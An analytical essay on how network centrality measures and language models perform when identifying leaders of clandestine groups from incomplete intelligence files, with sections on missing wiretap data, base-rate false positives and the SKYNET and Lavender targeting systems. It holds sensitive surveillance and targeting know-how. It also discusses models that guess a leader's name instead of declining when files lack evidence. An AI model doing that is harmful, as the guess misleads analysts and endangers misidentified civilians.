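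Neither study tests network analysis, because governments already knew who these leaders were. Even if Johnston is right about leaders, the result may not apply to the person with the highest betweenness, who may be a dispatcher. If Jordan is right, an agency could identify the leader correctly, remove him and still see little change.

### Language models and network calculations

A language model can write a few lines of code that call ordinary software to calculate centrality exactly. Most published tests instead ask the model to work from text, so they are a poor guide to the best system an agency could build. They still indicate what happens when somebody pastes a list of ties into a chat window and asks who is most important.

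Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, gave models small networks as text and changed how the text was written without changing the network. The models included two open-weight ones from OpenAI. The smaller, gpt-oss-20B, gave the right betweenness score 30 percent of the time with the original list of ties, 26 percent when they shuffled the list, and 22 percent when they shuffled it and also listed every tie in both directions. The larger gpt-oss-120B was steadier, falling from 39 to 36 percent. The smaller model's answer about a person's importance therefore sometimes depended on how the ties were listed, which should make no difference.

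The low scores may exaggerate how badly the models understood the problem. Gpt-oss-120B got degree right 98 percent of the time. On betweenness it scored 39 percent, the same as a far smaller model trained specifically on network problems. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the questions in *G1* and computed the correct answers with a software library called NetworkX. By default, NetworkX divides betweenness by the number of possible pairs, so C in the invented group would score 13/15, or about 0.87. A model that answered 13 would have the right idea and still be marked wrong, while an answer of zero would be marked right because zero is the same on both scales. This is only a possible explanation for why two such different models got the same score.

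Training helps with these problems. Guo and colleagues took a small Qwen model that averaged 19 percent on a set of hard network tasks, including betweenness, and rewarded it for correct answers to similar problems. Its average rose to 50 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which they tested with access to tools, averaged 59 percent on the same set. All these models are now old, but the results show that a model with tools available can still get many of these tasks wrong, perhaps because it doesn't use the tools or sets up the problem badly.

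Networks too large to fit in a model's input are even harder. In *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks*, Maurya and Liu (2026) gave models a summary of a random walk, which starts at one point in a network and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The models had to name the 20 points with the highest betweenness. OpenAI's o3 got 31.5 percent of them right, or about six of the 20. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 23 percent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 got 15 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6.5 percent.

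The test required guessing from partial information, so exact answers were impossible. O3 did much better on PageRank, at 81 percent. PageRank roughly reflects how often a random walker would visit each point, so the summary of the walk nearly contains that score. Betweenness depends on shortest paths across the whole network, and a random walk gives little information about those.

In a simpler test, Maurya and Liu gave three models, including GPT-4.1, a complete list of ties and asked them only to rearrange it into a list of each point's neighbours. As the networks grew, the models left out more ties and invented more. A program can do this without error, so there is no reason to use a language model for it.

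Language models may be more useful for questions about networks that have no standard formula. *GRAPHINFER-BENCH* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that require both the ties between points and the text attached to each point. It compared them with graph neural networks, which are small programs trained to learn patterns from a network and the data attached to its points.

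| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 | Best graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the subject of a hidden item from its neighbours | 46.7% | 43.3% | 61.3% |
| Judge whether a proposed link is real | 99.2% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Name the theme that a group has in common | 70.0% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Find the item that doesn't belong | 64.2% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Divide a mixed network into its groups (1 is perfect) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

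In the article's detailed results, Claude was clearly better than the graph neural networks at judging links and finding the odd one out. This contradicts the claim in the opening summary that those networks matched or beat the language models on every task. The comparison was also uneven, because the graph neural networks had trained on 1,000 examples of each task in each subject area and the language models had been given none. The language models had no list of permitted labels either, which probably lowered their scores on subjects and themes.

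If these results carried over to people, a model would be fairly good at noticing that someone doesn't fit in a group, but worse than a small specialised program at working out which people form separate cells. However, the networks consisted of research papers, shop products, patents, encyclopedia articles and physics questions. A paper's title usually describes its subject accurately, while a member of a clandestine group may use a false name and speak in code. None of the five tasks tested whether a model could identify who was in charge.

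Even when software does the arithmetic, someone has to decide whether a call counts as much as a meeting, whether old ties still count and which score to use. Al-Shehhi ranks second or seventh among the people connected with the September 11 attacks, depending only on which score is used. Many programs also treat the number attached to a tie as a distance, so if that number is a count of calls, two men who speak every day will appear far apart. If a language model makes these choices without mentioning them, the analyst sees an exact-looking score and cannot tell how easily it could have been different.

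### Signs of rank in what people write

The strongest case for language models is that they can use what people write as well as who contacts whom. In the invented group, no formula can distinguish the leader from the mechanic, but one message could. If A writes to B, "Move it to Thursday and tell the others," and B replies, "Yes, right away," a competent model should infer that A probably outranks B. It can also detect titles, requests for permission, apologies and reports on finished work. Older software could search for a list of titles, but it couldn't easily tell an order from a suggestion.

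Researchers have traditionally tested this on the Enron corpus, about half a million emails that an American regulator published after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's job titles are known, so researchers can compare their guesses with the real hierarchy. In *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy* (2012), Eric Gilbert found that employees wrote differently to people above them. For example, "thought you would" suggested that the recipient outranked the sender, and "let's discuss" suggested the opposite. These are statistical tendencies, so an analyst couldn't safely infer two people's relative rank from one such phrase.

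Another study of the same emails gives a reason to be cautious about inferring rank from text. In *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (2012), Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues compiled a larger record of who outranked whom and found that a simple network-based method did better than the text-based systems of the time could have done even at their best. A network score can compare any two people, while those systems could compare only people who had written to each other, and most pairs of employees never had.

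This seems to contradict the research on criminal groups, where the people with the most contacts are often not the leaders. The results probably differ because Enron's managers had no reason to hide and wrote to many people as part of managing them. A leader in a clandestine group has good reason to avoid contacts, so a high score there may be a sign that someone is not a leader. A method that works on a company's email can therefore fail on an armed group even if the software is good.

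Unlike older text systems, current language models can combine messages to infer rank. If A gives orders to B, and B gives orders to C, a model can infer that A outranks C even if the two have never spoken. It can also use what third parties say, such as a prisoner's remark that B "has to ask the old man about money". But extraction programs sometimes reverse a relation, and if one reversed entry puts C above B, the model can no longer infer that A outranks C.

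The Enron emails are no longer a reliable test of these abilities. They have been public for more than twenty years, as have many articles and court documents about the company's executives, and a language model has probably seen much of this material in training. If it ranks Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, near the top, the ranking may come from coverage of the scandal rather than from the emails. A fair test would use unpublished messages, or at least replace the names and recognisable details. It would give separate scores for pairs of people who had written to each other and pairs who hadn't, and compare the model's results with a ranking based simply on each person's number of contacts.

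The protest movements in Anthropic's account-linking evaluation were fictional, so a model couldn't answer from memory, but the evaluation didn't test whether it could work out who takes orders from whom. An intelligence service may be interested in both an organiser and a loud supporter, though perhaps only the organiser can call off a march.

The words people use can also mislead about rank in ways that are rare in office email. People may call an old man "sheikh" or "uncle" out of respect for his age. A young member may boast about commanding men he has never met. Someone who knows the police are listening may give false orders or address an unimportant cousin as the boss. A model trained mostly on ordinary text will often treat such language as accurate unless something else in the files contradicts it.

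A model can mistake the dispatcher for the leader even when everyone is honest. C spends all day telling people where to go, so most of the orders in the files come from C. A speaks only to B, perhaps in person. A model that counts orders will put C at the top, just as betweenness did. A more careful reader would notice B telling C, "He wants it on Thursday," which is good evidence that someone outranks B but doesn't name him. The system should then report that the group has a leader whom the files don't identify, but if it has to name someone for every position, it will name the wrong man.

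## What missing data does to a ranking

Police forces ranked suspects by their contacts long before language models existed. Analysts drew charts with the best-connected suspect in the middle, a method taught in FBI and Scotland Yard training manuals. Sparrow (1991), in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, pointed out that this suspect may only be the one the police know most about. If an agency then concentrates on that person, it finds more of their contacts, and the next chart seems to confirm the first.

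Sparrow wanted police to use more network analysis and thought betweenness was one of the more useful measures. But the existing research on incomplete networks assumed that ties were missing at random, while the gaps in criminal records are partly systematic. Sparrow wrote that the focus of the data is "determined more by the prior subjective judgments of investigators than by objective ...".

Records are missing at random when they are lost purely by chance, as when a faulty disk loses one call in ten. Other gaps depend on how people behave or where data is collected. A leader may avoid the telephone, which makes his ties less likely to be recorded than his driver's. Collectors may have watched one town and ignored the next. If the boundary of the group is unclear, someone also has to decide who belongs in the network before calculating anything.

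That decision can remove most of the people in the file. *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a Montreal drug investigation in which 318 people appeared in the surveillance data but only 110 were in the final network. Most of the other 208 were people whom callers had mentioned but the police had never detected, and some were relatives or legitimate businesspeople. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of known traffickers, but it could also exclude a boss who never uses the phone and appears only as a name that others mention.

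Bright, Brewer and Morselli's *Using social network analysis to study crime* (2021) reviewed 72 studies based on police, prosecution and court records. Missing data was the most common problem, mentioned in 46 of the studies. Centrality was a main part of the analysis in 79 percent of them, but Bright and colleagues warn that a high centrality score may show how closely investigators watched someone.

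### One tapped phone

In the invented group of seven, C, the dispatcher, had the highest betweenness, at 13. F, the driver, had 5, and A, the leader, had zero. If the police know none of this and tap only F's phone, the calls might link F to C, to G, the mechanic, and to three outsiders: F's sister, F's landlord and a tyre seller. These five contacts form 10 pairs, and in the file the only path between any two of them runs through F. F's betweenness is therefore 10, and C's is zero.

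Every tie in this file is real, but the ranking mostly reflects which phone was chosen. Choosing a different phone would have produced a different ranking. The alternatives shown here assume that only F has contacts outside the group.

| Phone the police tap | Highest betweenness | Members missing from the file |
|---|---|---|
| A (leader) | Nobody, all score 0 | C, D, E, F, G |
| B (deputy) | B, with 1 | D, E, F, G |
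| C (dispatcher) | C, with 6 | A, G |
| F (driver) | F, with 10 | A, B, D, E |

Random losses would do less harm here. C keeps the highest score whichever one of the group's six ties is lost. The tap on F caught only two of the six, so a fairer comparison is a file in which two ties survive by chance. Of the 15 possible pairs, C comes first in six, nobody scores anything in seven, and the wrong person (B or F) comes first in two. A large random loss therefore often leaves the analyst with no answer, which is at least obvious, while the tap on F always gives a wrong answer.

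Even a complete record doesn't settle who comes first until somebody decides whether the outsiders belong in the group. If the police recorded every tie of all ten people, F would score 26 and C would score 25. If they then left out the sister, the landlord and the tyre seller, C would be far ahead again, with 13 to F's 5. Bright and colleagues cite a real example, an analysis of the 2005 London bombings that gave entirely different results for a single cell and for the larger network.

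More collection can correct the mistake. If the police next tap C's phone and then drop the outsiders, C rises to the top with 9, against 4 for F. But the first ranking gives them no reason to choose C, who scores zero, the same as the tyre seller, so they would have to listen to the calls to find one.

### What random tests can show

Researchers usually study missing data by taking a network, treating it as complete, deleting part of it and recalculating the scores. Elizabeth Costenbader and Thomas Valente did this in 2003 with 59 real networks and 11 centrality measures. Scores from the reduced networks were often fairly well correlated with the originals, but the absolute differences were sometimes substantial.

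Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, removed people or ties from randomly generated networks, or added false ones. The accuracy of the centrality scores fell smoothly and predictably as the errors increased. They concluded that researchers should be able to attach a margin of error to the scores, at least for random networks with random errors.

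For someone reading a ranking, the most useful measure comes from Martin and Niemeyer (2017), in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*. It is the chance that two randomly chosen people are in the right order:

reliability = pairs in the right order / (pairs in the right order + pairs in the wrong order)

A value of 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin. The real networks tested included one of 62 dolphins and one of 198 jazz musicians.

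| Change to the network | Betweenness, dolphins | Betweenness, jazz | Degree, dolphins | Degree, jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ties removed | 91.4% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 30% of ties removed | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| 30% of individuals removed | 82.8% | 90.5% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| 10% false ties added | 80.8% | 82.3% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

These results suggest that small random losses do little harm to a ranking, especially one based on degree. They also suggest that false ties added by software are a bigger danger to betweenness than ties it misses. In three of the four real networks, adding 10 percent false ties did more harm to betweenness than removing 30 percent of the true ones. A false tie can create a shortcut between distant parts of a network, which changes the shortest paths of many people at once.

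The measure is less reassuring about how leaders are ranked. It averages over all pairs, most of which involve people nobody would consider attacking. It also leaves out people missing from the damaged network, who have no score to compare. In the tapped-phone file, only C, F and G of the original seven people have scores to compare. F and G are in the right order, C and F are in the wrong order, and C and G are tied, so that pair doesn't count. The reliability is therefore 50 percent, a figure that does not count the leader's absence as an error.

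Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, examined whole networks instead of individual ranks. The main example was a network of 16,726 physicists, linked by the papers they had written together. Kossinets deleted authors or papers at random and treated an error of up to 10 percent as tolerable. The average number of contacts stayed within that limit until about 10 percent of the authors or 14 percent of the papers were missing. The size of the largest connected group stayed within it only until about 8 percent of the authors were missing.

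Kossinets also simulated people who stay in the network but don't report their contacts. The estimate of the average number of contacts then stayed reasonably accurate with up to about 30 percent of people not responding, because a tie is lost only if neither person reports it. Telephone taps work similarly, since a man with an untapped phone still appears in the file if he calls a tapped one. In the invented group, taps on B and C would reveal five of the six ties, but it would be difficult to choose the right two phones.

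Real gaps in the data also tend to come in groups. If investigators don't know about a weekly card game, they miss every tie formed there. Errors can cancel out. In the physics network, missing papers made people look more tightly clustered than they were, while unreported ties made them look less so. An analyst who corrects only one of these errors can end up with a worse estimate.

### When important people are missing

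Tests that delete people at random mostly remove unimportant ones, so they probably understate the error in a ranking when leaders hide. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (Martin, 2017) reports an earlier finding by Jeffrey Smith and colleagues that rankings become less reliable when the missing people are more central.

Martin's own experiments concerned people who go missing together, for example because a whole community refuses to take part in a survey. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, rankings were generally more reliable when people went missing together than when the same number went missing at random. In the opening summary, Martin names betweenness as an exception in networks with a few very well-connected people, but the detailed results for those networks show almost no effect on betweenness and a loss of reliability for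 closeness.

An agency that has never heard of one cell may still rank the members of the other cells fairly well. But the test compares only people who are still in the network, so a good result doesn't mean the agency has found the most important people.

Ficara and colleagues tested nine networks drawn from police work and research on armed groups. Six came from Mafia investigations, and the others covered a Stockholm street gang, Montreal drug traffickers, and Abu Sayyaf Group kidnappers in the Philippines. The researchers randomly removed up to 10 percent of the ties, or cut off up to 10 percent of the people from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. They then scored each damaged network's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity stayed at 0.8 or above when 2 percent of the ties were removed, but fell to about 0.2 when 2 percent of the people were cut off.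 Ficara and colleagues conclude that failing to investigate one suspect distorts the network much more than missing a few calls.

That is plausible, but the size of the difference is odd. Each tie has two ends, so cutting off 2 percent of the people at random removes only about 4 percent of the ties, yet removing 10 percent of the ties lowered the similarity by only about 30 percent. The score must depend on something besides the number of lost ties. A similarity of 0.2 doesn't mean that 80 percent of an analyst's conclusions would be wrong, and it doesn't show whether the people at the top of a ranking would have kept their places.

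All such tests start from a record that somebody treats as complete. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, compared 16 centrality measures on 113 networks, including ones for the September 11 attacks, the 2004 Madrid bombings and a terrorist group in Mali, and found some measures highly vulnerable to missing data. But Shvydun acknowledges that most of the networks were already incomplete. About 44 percent of the 113 linked film characters who share scenes. Those networks avoid this problem, but film characters, unlike members of a terrorist group, have no reason to hide their contacts.

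### The same case in different records

Researchers can also study missing data by comparing several records of one investigation. Ficara and colleagues describe networks built from three records of a case against the 'Ndrangheta for drug trafficking and other crimes. All three cover the same 182 people.

| Record | Ties | People without any tie | Most ties held by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps | 247 | 0 | 32 |
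| Arrest warrant | 189 | 36 | 29 |
| Judgment | 113 | 93 | 13 |

According to Bright and colleagues, Giulia Berlusconi found in 2013 that people at the edge of a network tend to drop out of the records between the investigation and the court judgment. More than half the people on the wiretaps in her study have no ties left in the judgment. The best-connected people remain, although with fewer ties, and Berlusconi concluded that warrants and judgments seem to be reliable sources for identifying the key players.

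This is encouraging for a researcher who has only court papers, but it is weaker evidence that the police had the right people in the first place. The three records come from one investigation, and the later ones contain what prosecutors and judges found useful. If the police had tapped the wrong phones at the start, the same wrong people could have come first in all three. Bright and colleagues describe a trade-off in which later records are more accurate than early ones but cover fewer people.

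Records collected by different methods make a better test. Cavallaro, Bagdasar and colleagues (2021), in *Graph and Network Theory for the analysis of Criminal Networks*, return to the Sicilian investigation in which police recorded 101 people at meetings and 100 on the telephone. Only 47 people appear in both records, so each record misses about a third of the 154 people identified in total. Cavallaro and colleagues think the clans preferred to talk face to face because they feared interception. Bosses used funerals and religious processions to pass messages to their closest subordinates.

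The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many people both records missed, though not who they were. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The meetings included 47 percent of the people on the telephone. If they included the same share of everyone involved, the total would be about 215, leaving roughly 60 people in neither record. The true number could be higher if police used both methods on the same suspects, or lower if people who went to meetings deliberately avoided the phone.

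### Can analysts repair the gaps?

Software can try to predict the missing ties, commonly by looking for people who share several contacts, since they often know each other. In the invented group this would fail completely, because no two people who share a contact have a tie. The method might link B and F, who both know C, and C's betweenness would then fall because B could reach F directly. The method should work better among relatives and neighbours than in a group that deliberately keeps its members apart, as the September 11 hijackers did.

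Predictions of this kind also can't add people who are missing from the data. Using the file from F's phone, the software could propose a tie between C and the tyre seller, but not one involving A, who doesn't appear in the file.

*A Comparison Study of Tie Non-response Treatments in Social Networks Analysis* examines four ways of handling unanswered survey questions about ties, including cases where the gaps are not random. For estimating degree, leaving out people with incomplete answers worked worst, and the other three methods, including reconstructing the missing ties, did quite well. Survey researchers know who didn't answer, but an intelligence agency may not know that someone missing from its files exists.

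Martin and Niemeyer tried filling gaps in the network with plausible ties or people, then used the repaired network to estimate how reliable the ranking was. This worked on simple random networks but rarely on real ones. They illustrate the problem with a star-shaped network, in which one person is linked to everyone else. If some of those ties are missing, software that adds ties at random will mostly link the outer people to one another, which makes the network less like the original.

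A language model can predict missing ties from better clues than shared contacts. It might detect that two men mention the same wedding, or that one knows about an argument only the other witnessed. A predicted tie is still only a lead, and it should stay separate from the recorded ties.

Bright and colleagues recommend combining sources, and think two are better than one, although the value of a third or fourth is less clear. The best combinations use sources with different weaknesses, so meeting records would probably add more to a phone tap than a second set of phone records would.

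Combining files brings back the problem of matching names. Sparrow suggested looking for pairs of entries that have many contacts in common but no tie to each other, because they may be one person under two names. But accomplices with the same job can fit this pattern too. In the invented group, D and E are both lookouts who deal only with C, and a program that made no other checks might merge them. Sparrow added that the method depends on the agencies having observed similar kinds of contact.

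An agency can also report a range of ranks instead of one. Martin and Niemeyer had most success by removing more data from the file, in the way the analyst thinks the original data went missing, and measuring how much the order changes. On the full seven-person network, removing each tie in turn leaves C first every time, while F's position varies from second to joint last. The analyst could then report that C's position is fairly secure and F's isn't.

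The same procedure is dangerous when applied to the file from F's phone. F still comes first whichever tie the analyst removes, with a score of 6 instead of 10. The range is as narrow as possible, but the answer is wrong because the procedure assumes that ties went missing at random, whereas the police had listened to only one person.

A better check is to ask what would change the result. If C turned out to have as many contacts as F, with no overlap between them, the two would have equal scores, so F's lead depends on something the police have never looked into. Bright and colleagues similarly suggest recording whom the investigation started with and comparing those people's scores with everyone else's. If nearly all the top names were the original suspects, the ranking might add little to what the investigators already believed.

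### Do models admit that the files don't show the answer?

Suppose an analyst gives a language model the calls from F's phone and asks who runs the group. The model might reply that F coordinates at least five people and is the main link between them. That would be a reasonable summary of the calls but wrong about the group, and the analyst couldn't tell from the reply that the police had tapped only one phone. A chart of the same calls would show a star with F in the middle, which might make an experienced analyst suspicious, but the model's fluent prose would give no such warning.

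Giving the model a record of which phones the agency tapped, along with the calls, would help. Its output could then include a warning that tapping any one phone produces a star-shaped network centred on that phone. Many files lack this record, and after several agencies have merged their data, perhaps nobody knows whose phones were tapped.

Missing data would limit even a perfect model. Two different groups could produce exactly the same calls on F's phone. In one, F is in charge and C is a customer. In the other, A gives orders to C through B, and F only drives. A model that receives only these calls can't tell the groups apart, and if both are equally likely, it can't be right more than half the time on average. Its training may have taught it that leaders often avoid the phone, which could help it judge which explanation is more likely, but that wouldn't give it A's name.

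Files can also imply things that nobody states in them. For example, a remark by C may suggest that C answers to someone else. A model might then report an unidentified leader, or it might go on to name someone.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could identify Hacker News users. Encouragingly, when it failed to find the right name, it gave no answer, rather than a wrong one, roughly three-quarters of the time. But the model could search the web for confirmation, and every user had a public profile for it to find.

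A broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave worse results. It tried 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no answer or lacked the information needed to give one. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at this on average. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

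Adding documents can make a model answer when it should decline to. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer from retrieved passages, as they would from intelligence files. When the passages didn't contain enough information, even the best models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of none. One of Google's Gemma models answered wrongly 10.2 percent of the time without any passages and 66.1 percent of the time with insufficient ones. The relevant material apparently made the model much more likely to guess, and an incomplete intelligence file could have the same effect, since it is full of relevant names.

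Part of the cause may be how developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does better by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent, and almost never declined to answer. A version of GPT-5 was right 22 percent of the time but wrong only 26 percent, because it declined to answer about half the questions. On a test that counts only correct answers, the older model would score slightly higher.

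The OpenAI comparison suggests that developers can teach models to decline to answer when they are unsure. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and some may be much better at this. But the tests mostly used general knowledge and ordinary documents, so they can't show how often a current model would name the wrong leader from a partial file.

An agency could test whether a model names a leader without evidence by using closed cases in which the agency knows who was in charge. It would remove every document that directly or indirectly identifies the leader, then ask the model again who the leader was. The correct answer would be that the files don't show this. Any name would count as an error, even the right one, because the model would have no evidence for it.

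## How often the wrong person is flagged

Agencies also search whole populations for members of a group whom they haven't yet identified. Some of the people a system flags will be false positives, who don't belong to the group. Their number depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group. Almost everyone in most populations is a civilian, so a system that is rarely wrong about any one person can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

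### One member in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 people in a region belong to an armed group, and a system flags 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 members and 9,990 other people, so only about 8 percent of those it flags would be members.

The developer could truthfully call this system 99 percent accurate, because it classifies 989,910 of the million people correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 percent accurate. Someone who has to act on the list needs a different figure:

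share of flagged people who are members = members flagged / (members flagged + others flagged)

Finding more members barely changes the share of flagged people who are members. Even if the system found all 1,000, that share would rise only to 9 percent. Cutting the proportion of non-members wrongly flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent, but slightly more than half the people on the list would still be there by mistake.

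The list is still useful for deciding whose files to read next, because a person picked from it is about 83 times as likely to be a member as a resident picked at random. It would be a terrible basis for an attack, since 11 of every 12 people on it are civilians, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

### Fewer people or more evidence

An agency can raise the share of flags that are correct by searching a smaller group with a higher base rate. Suppose it looks only at 10,000 people who have been in contact with known members, and 500 of them belong to the armed group. The same system now flags 450 members and 95 others, so 83 percent of the flags are right. But it can't find the other 500 members, who are not among the 10,000.

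The improvement may also be smaller, because relatives, neighbours and shopkeepers who deal with members look more like members than strangers do. If the system wrongly flags 10 percent of these contacts, the share of flags that are correct falls to 32 percent.

A second source of evidence can help even more. Suppose the agency runs another check, with the same error rates, on everyone the first system flagged. If the two are independent, both will flag 810 members and about 100 others, so 89 percent of the remaining flags are right.

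| Search | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 contacts of known members | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| The same contacts, if 10% of the civilians look like members | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Whole population, with an independent second check | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Whole population, with a second check that repeats half the first one's false positives | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

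Independence here means that when one source is wrong about somebody, the other is no more likely to be wrong about the same person. Two reports that Khalid belongs to the group aren't independent if both come from one informer, who may be lying.

Technical evidence can have the same weakness. If a call record and a location track come from one phone, and the agency is wrong about who carries the phone, it will attribute both to the wrong person, even though they may look like two kinds of evidence.

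### SKYNET and the journalist

The base rate was very low when the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, looked for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. Its SKYNET program analysed metadata, such as whom a phone called and where it went. In 2012 analysts fed it 55 million phone records from Pakistan, according to leaked slides described in The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). SKYNET scored each phone user by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, based on 80 properties of the user, as Ars Technica's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) explains.

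The NSA had very few known couriers on which to train its program. Its *SKYNET* slides mention seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers. The analysts held back each pair in turn, trained the program to distinguish the rest from other Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the pair they had held back. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged about 180 of the random phones, or 0.18 percent.

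Holding back the pair the program must find is sound practice, but seven examples are far too few. Even if they were typical, a threshold that catches about half of them might catch anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 percent of other couriers' phones. The data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the program, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

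To get more training examples, the NSA analysts collected phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report could belong to someone with an innocent connection to a courier, such as a dentist. Selecting for unusual travel also risks training the program on the analysts' existing assumptions about couriers.

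Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that an error rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million records would produce about 99,000 false positives. If 1,000 (an invented figure) of the 55 million records were for couriers' phones, the program would find 500 of them, and about one in 200 flagged phones would be a courier's. According to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016), the slides also give a rate of 0.008 percent in some cases, which would still mean 4,400 false positives, or about nine for every courier found.

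The 99,000 is a calculation, and nobody has shown that the NSA ever drew up such a list. According to the slides, 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores in one test were already under surveillance, while a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one. The NSA took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The program was clearly doing better than chance, but we can't conclude anything from this about the other 479 phones, and the owners of the 21 were not necessarily couriers.

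Among phones travelling between Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, so his calls and travel could have resembled a courier's for innocent reasons. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and an employee of Al Jazeera. He "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood.

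The accusation against Zaidan may not have started with SKYNET. The slide gives him a number from a terrorist watch list, which suggests, as The Intercept points out, that the government already had a file on him. If his phone was also one of the 21 under surveillance, the NSA's test would have counted flagging him as a success, even if the agency was wrong about him. A program scored this way can't correct the agency's mistakes, because repeating them counts as a correct result.

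### Did SKYNET lead to strikes?

In their Ars Technica article, Grothoff and Porup noted that American drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. They suggested that SKYNET might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, possibly leading to their deaths. The headline claim that the program "may be killing thousands" spread much further than the uncertainty in the text.

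Others thought the article went too far. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* disputed the claim about deaths, although experts consulted for it agreed that the training data and testing were poor. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, called the headline sensationalist and preferred the Guardian's more restrained account, which described the approach as fairly normal for sifting data.

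The numbers are also evidence that a high score was not enough for a strike. The drones killed at most 4,000 people, over a period that began years before the slides, while the 0.18 percent threshold would have wrongly flagged about 99,000 people. Zaidan, who had the top score on that route in 2012, was still running Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau in 2015.

SKYNET could still have played a smaller role, since a high score could have led analysts to open a file that eventually contributed to a strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA refused to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results. There is no public evidence that a SKYNET score led to anyone's death, but there isn't enough information to rule it out.

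### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli army's scoring system, was much more directly connected to actual attacks, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024). It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and those above a threshold became potential targets.

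Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed whenever the army moved the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

The reported 10 percent error comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence, and B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each person.

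That 10 percent is a share of the people on the list, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were listed by mistake, or roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. If Lavender had instead wrongly flagged 1 percent of those residents, as the system in the invented case did, it would have put more than 22,000 of them on the list.

What the staff counted as correct is a bigger problem than the sample size, since a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so someone "affiliated" with it might be a police officer or a civil defence worker. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10 percent of those on the list were not fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry,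 which would make the program more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

The rate also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. Suppose a list of 20,000 people is 10 percent wrong, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 more, of whom 30 percent are wrong. The full list then contains 7,100 mistakes and is 19 percent wrong, but people may still quote the original 10 percent. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to include police and civil defence staff.

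B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or somebody else. The officers also mentioned people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. A manual check can catch these mistakes only if it uses evidence that doesn't depend on the same phone or name. The magazine does not describe the evidence the staff used to check their sample.

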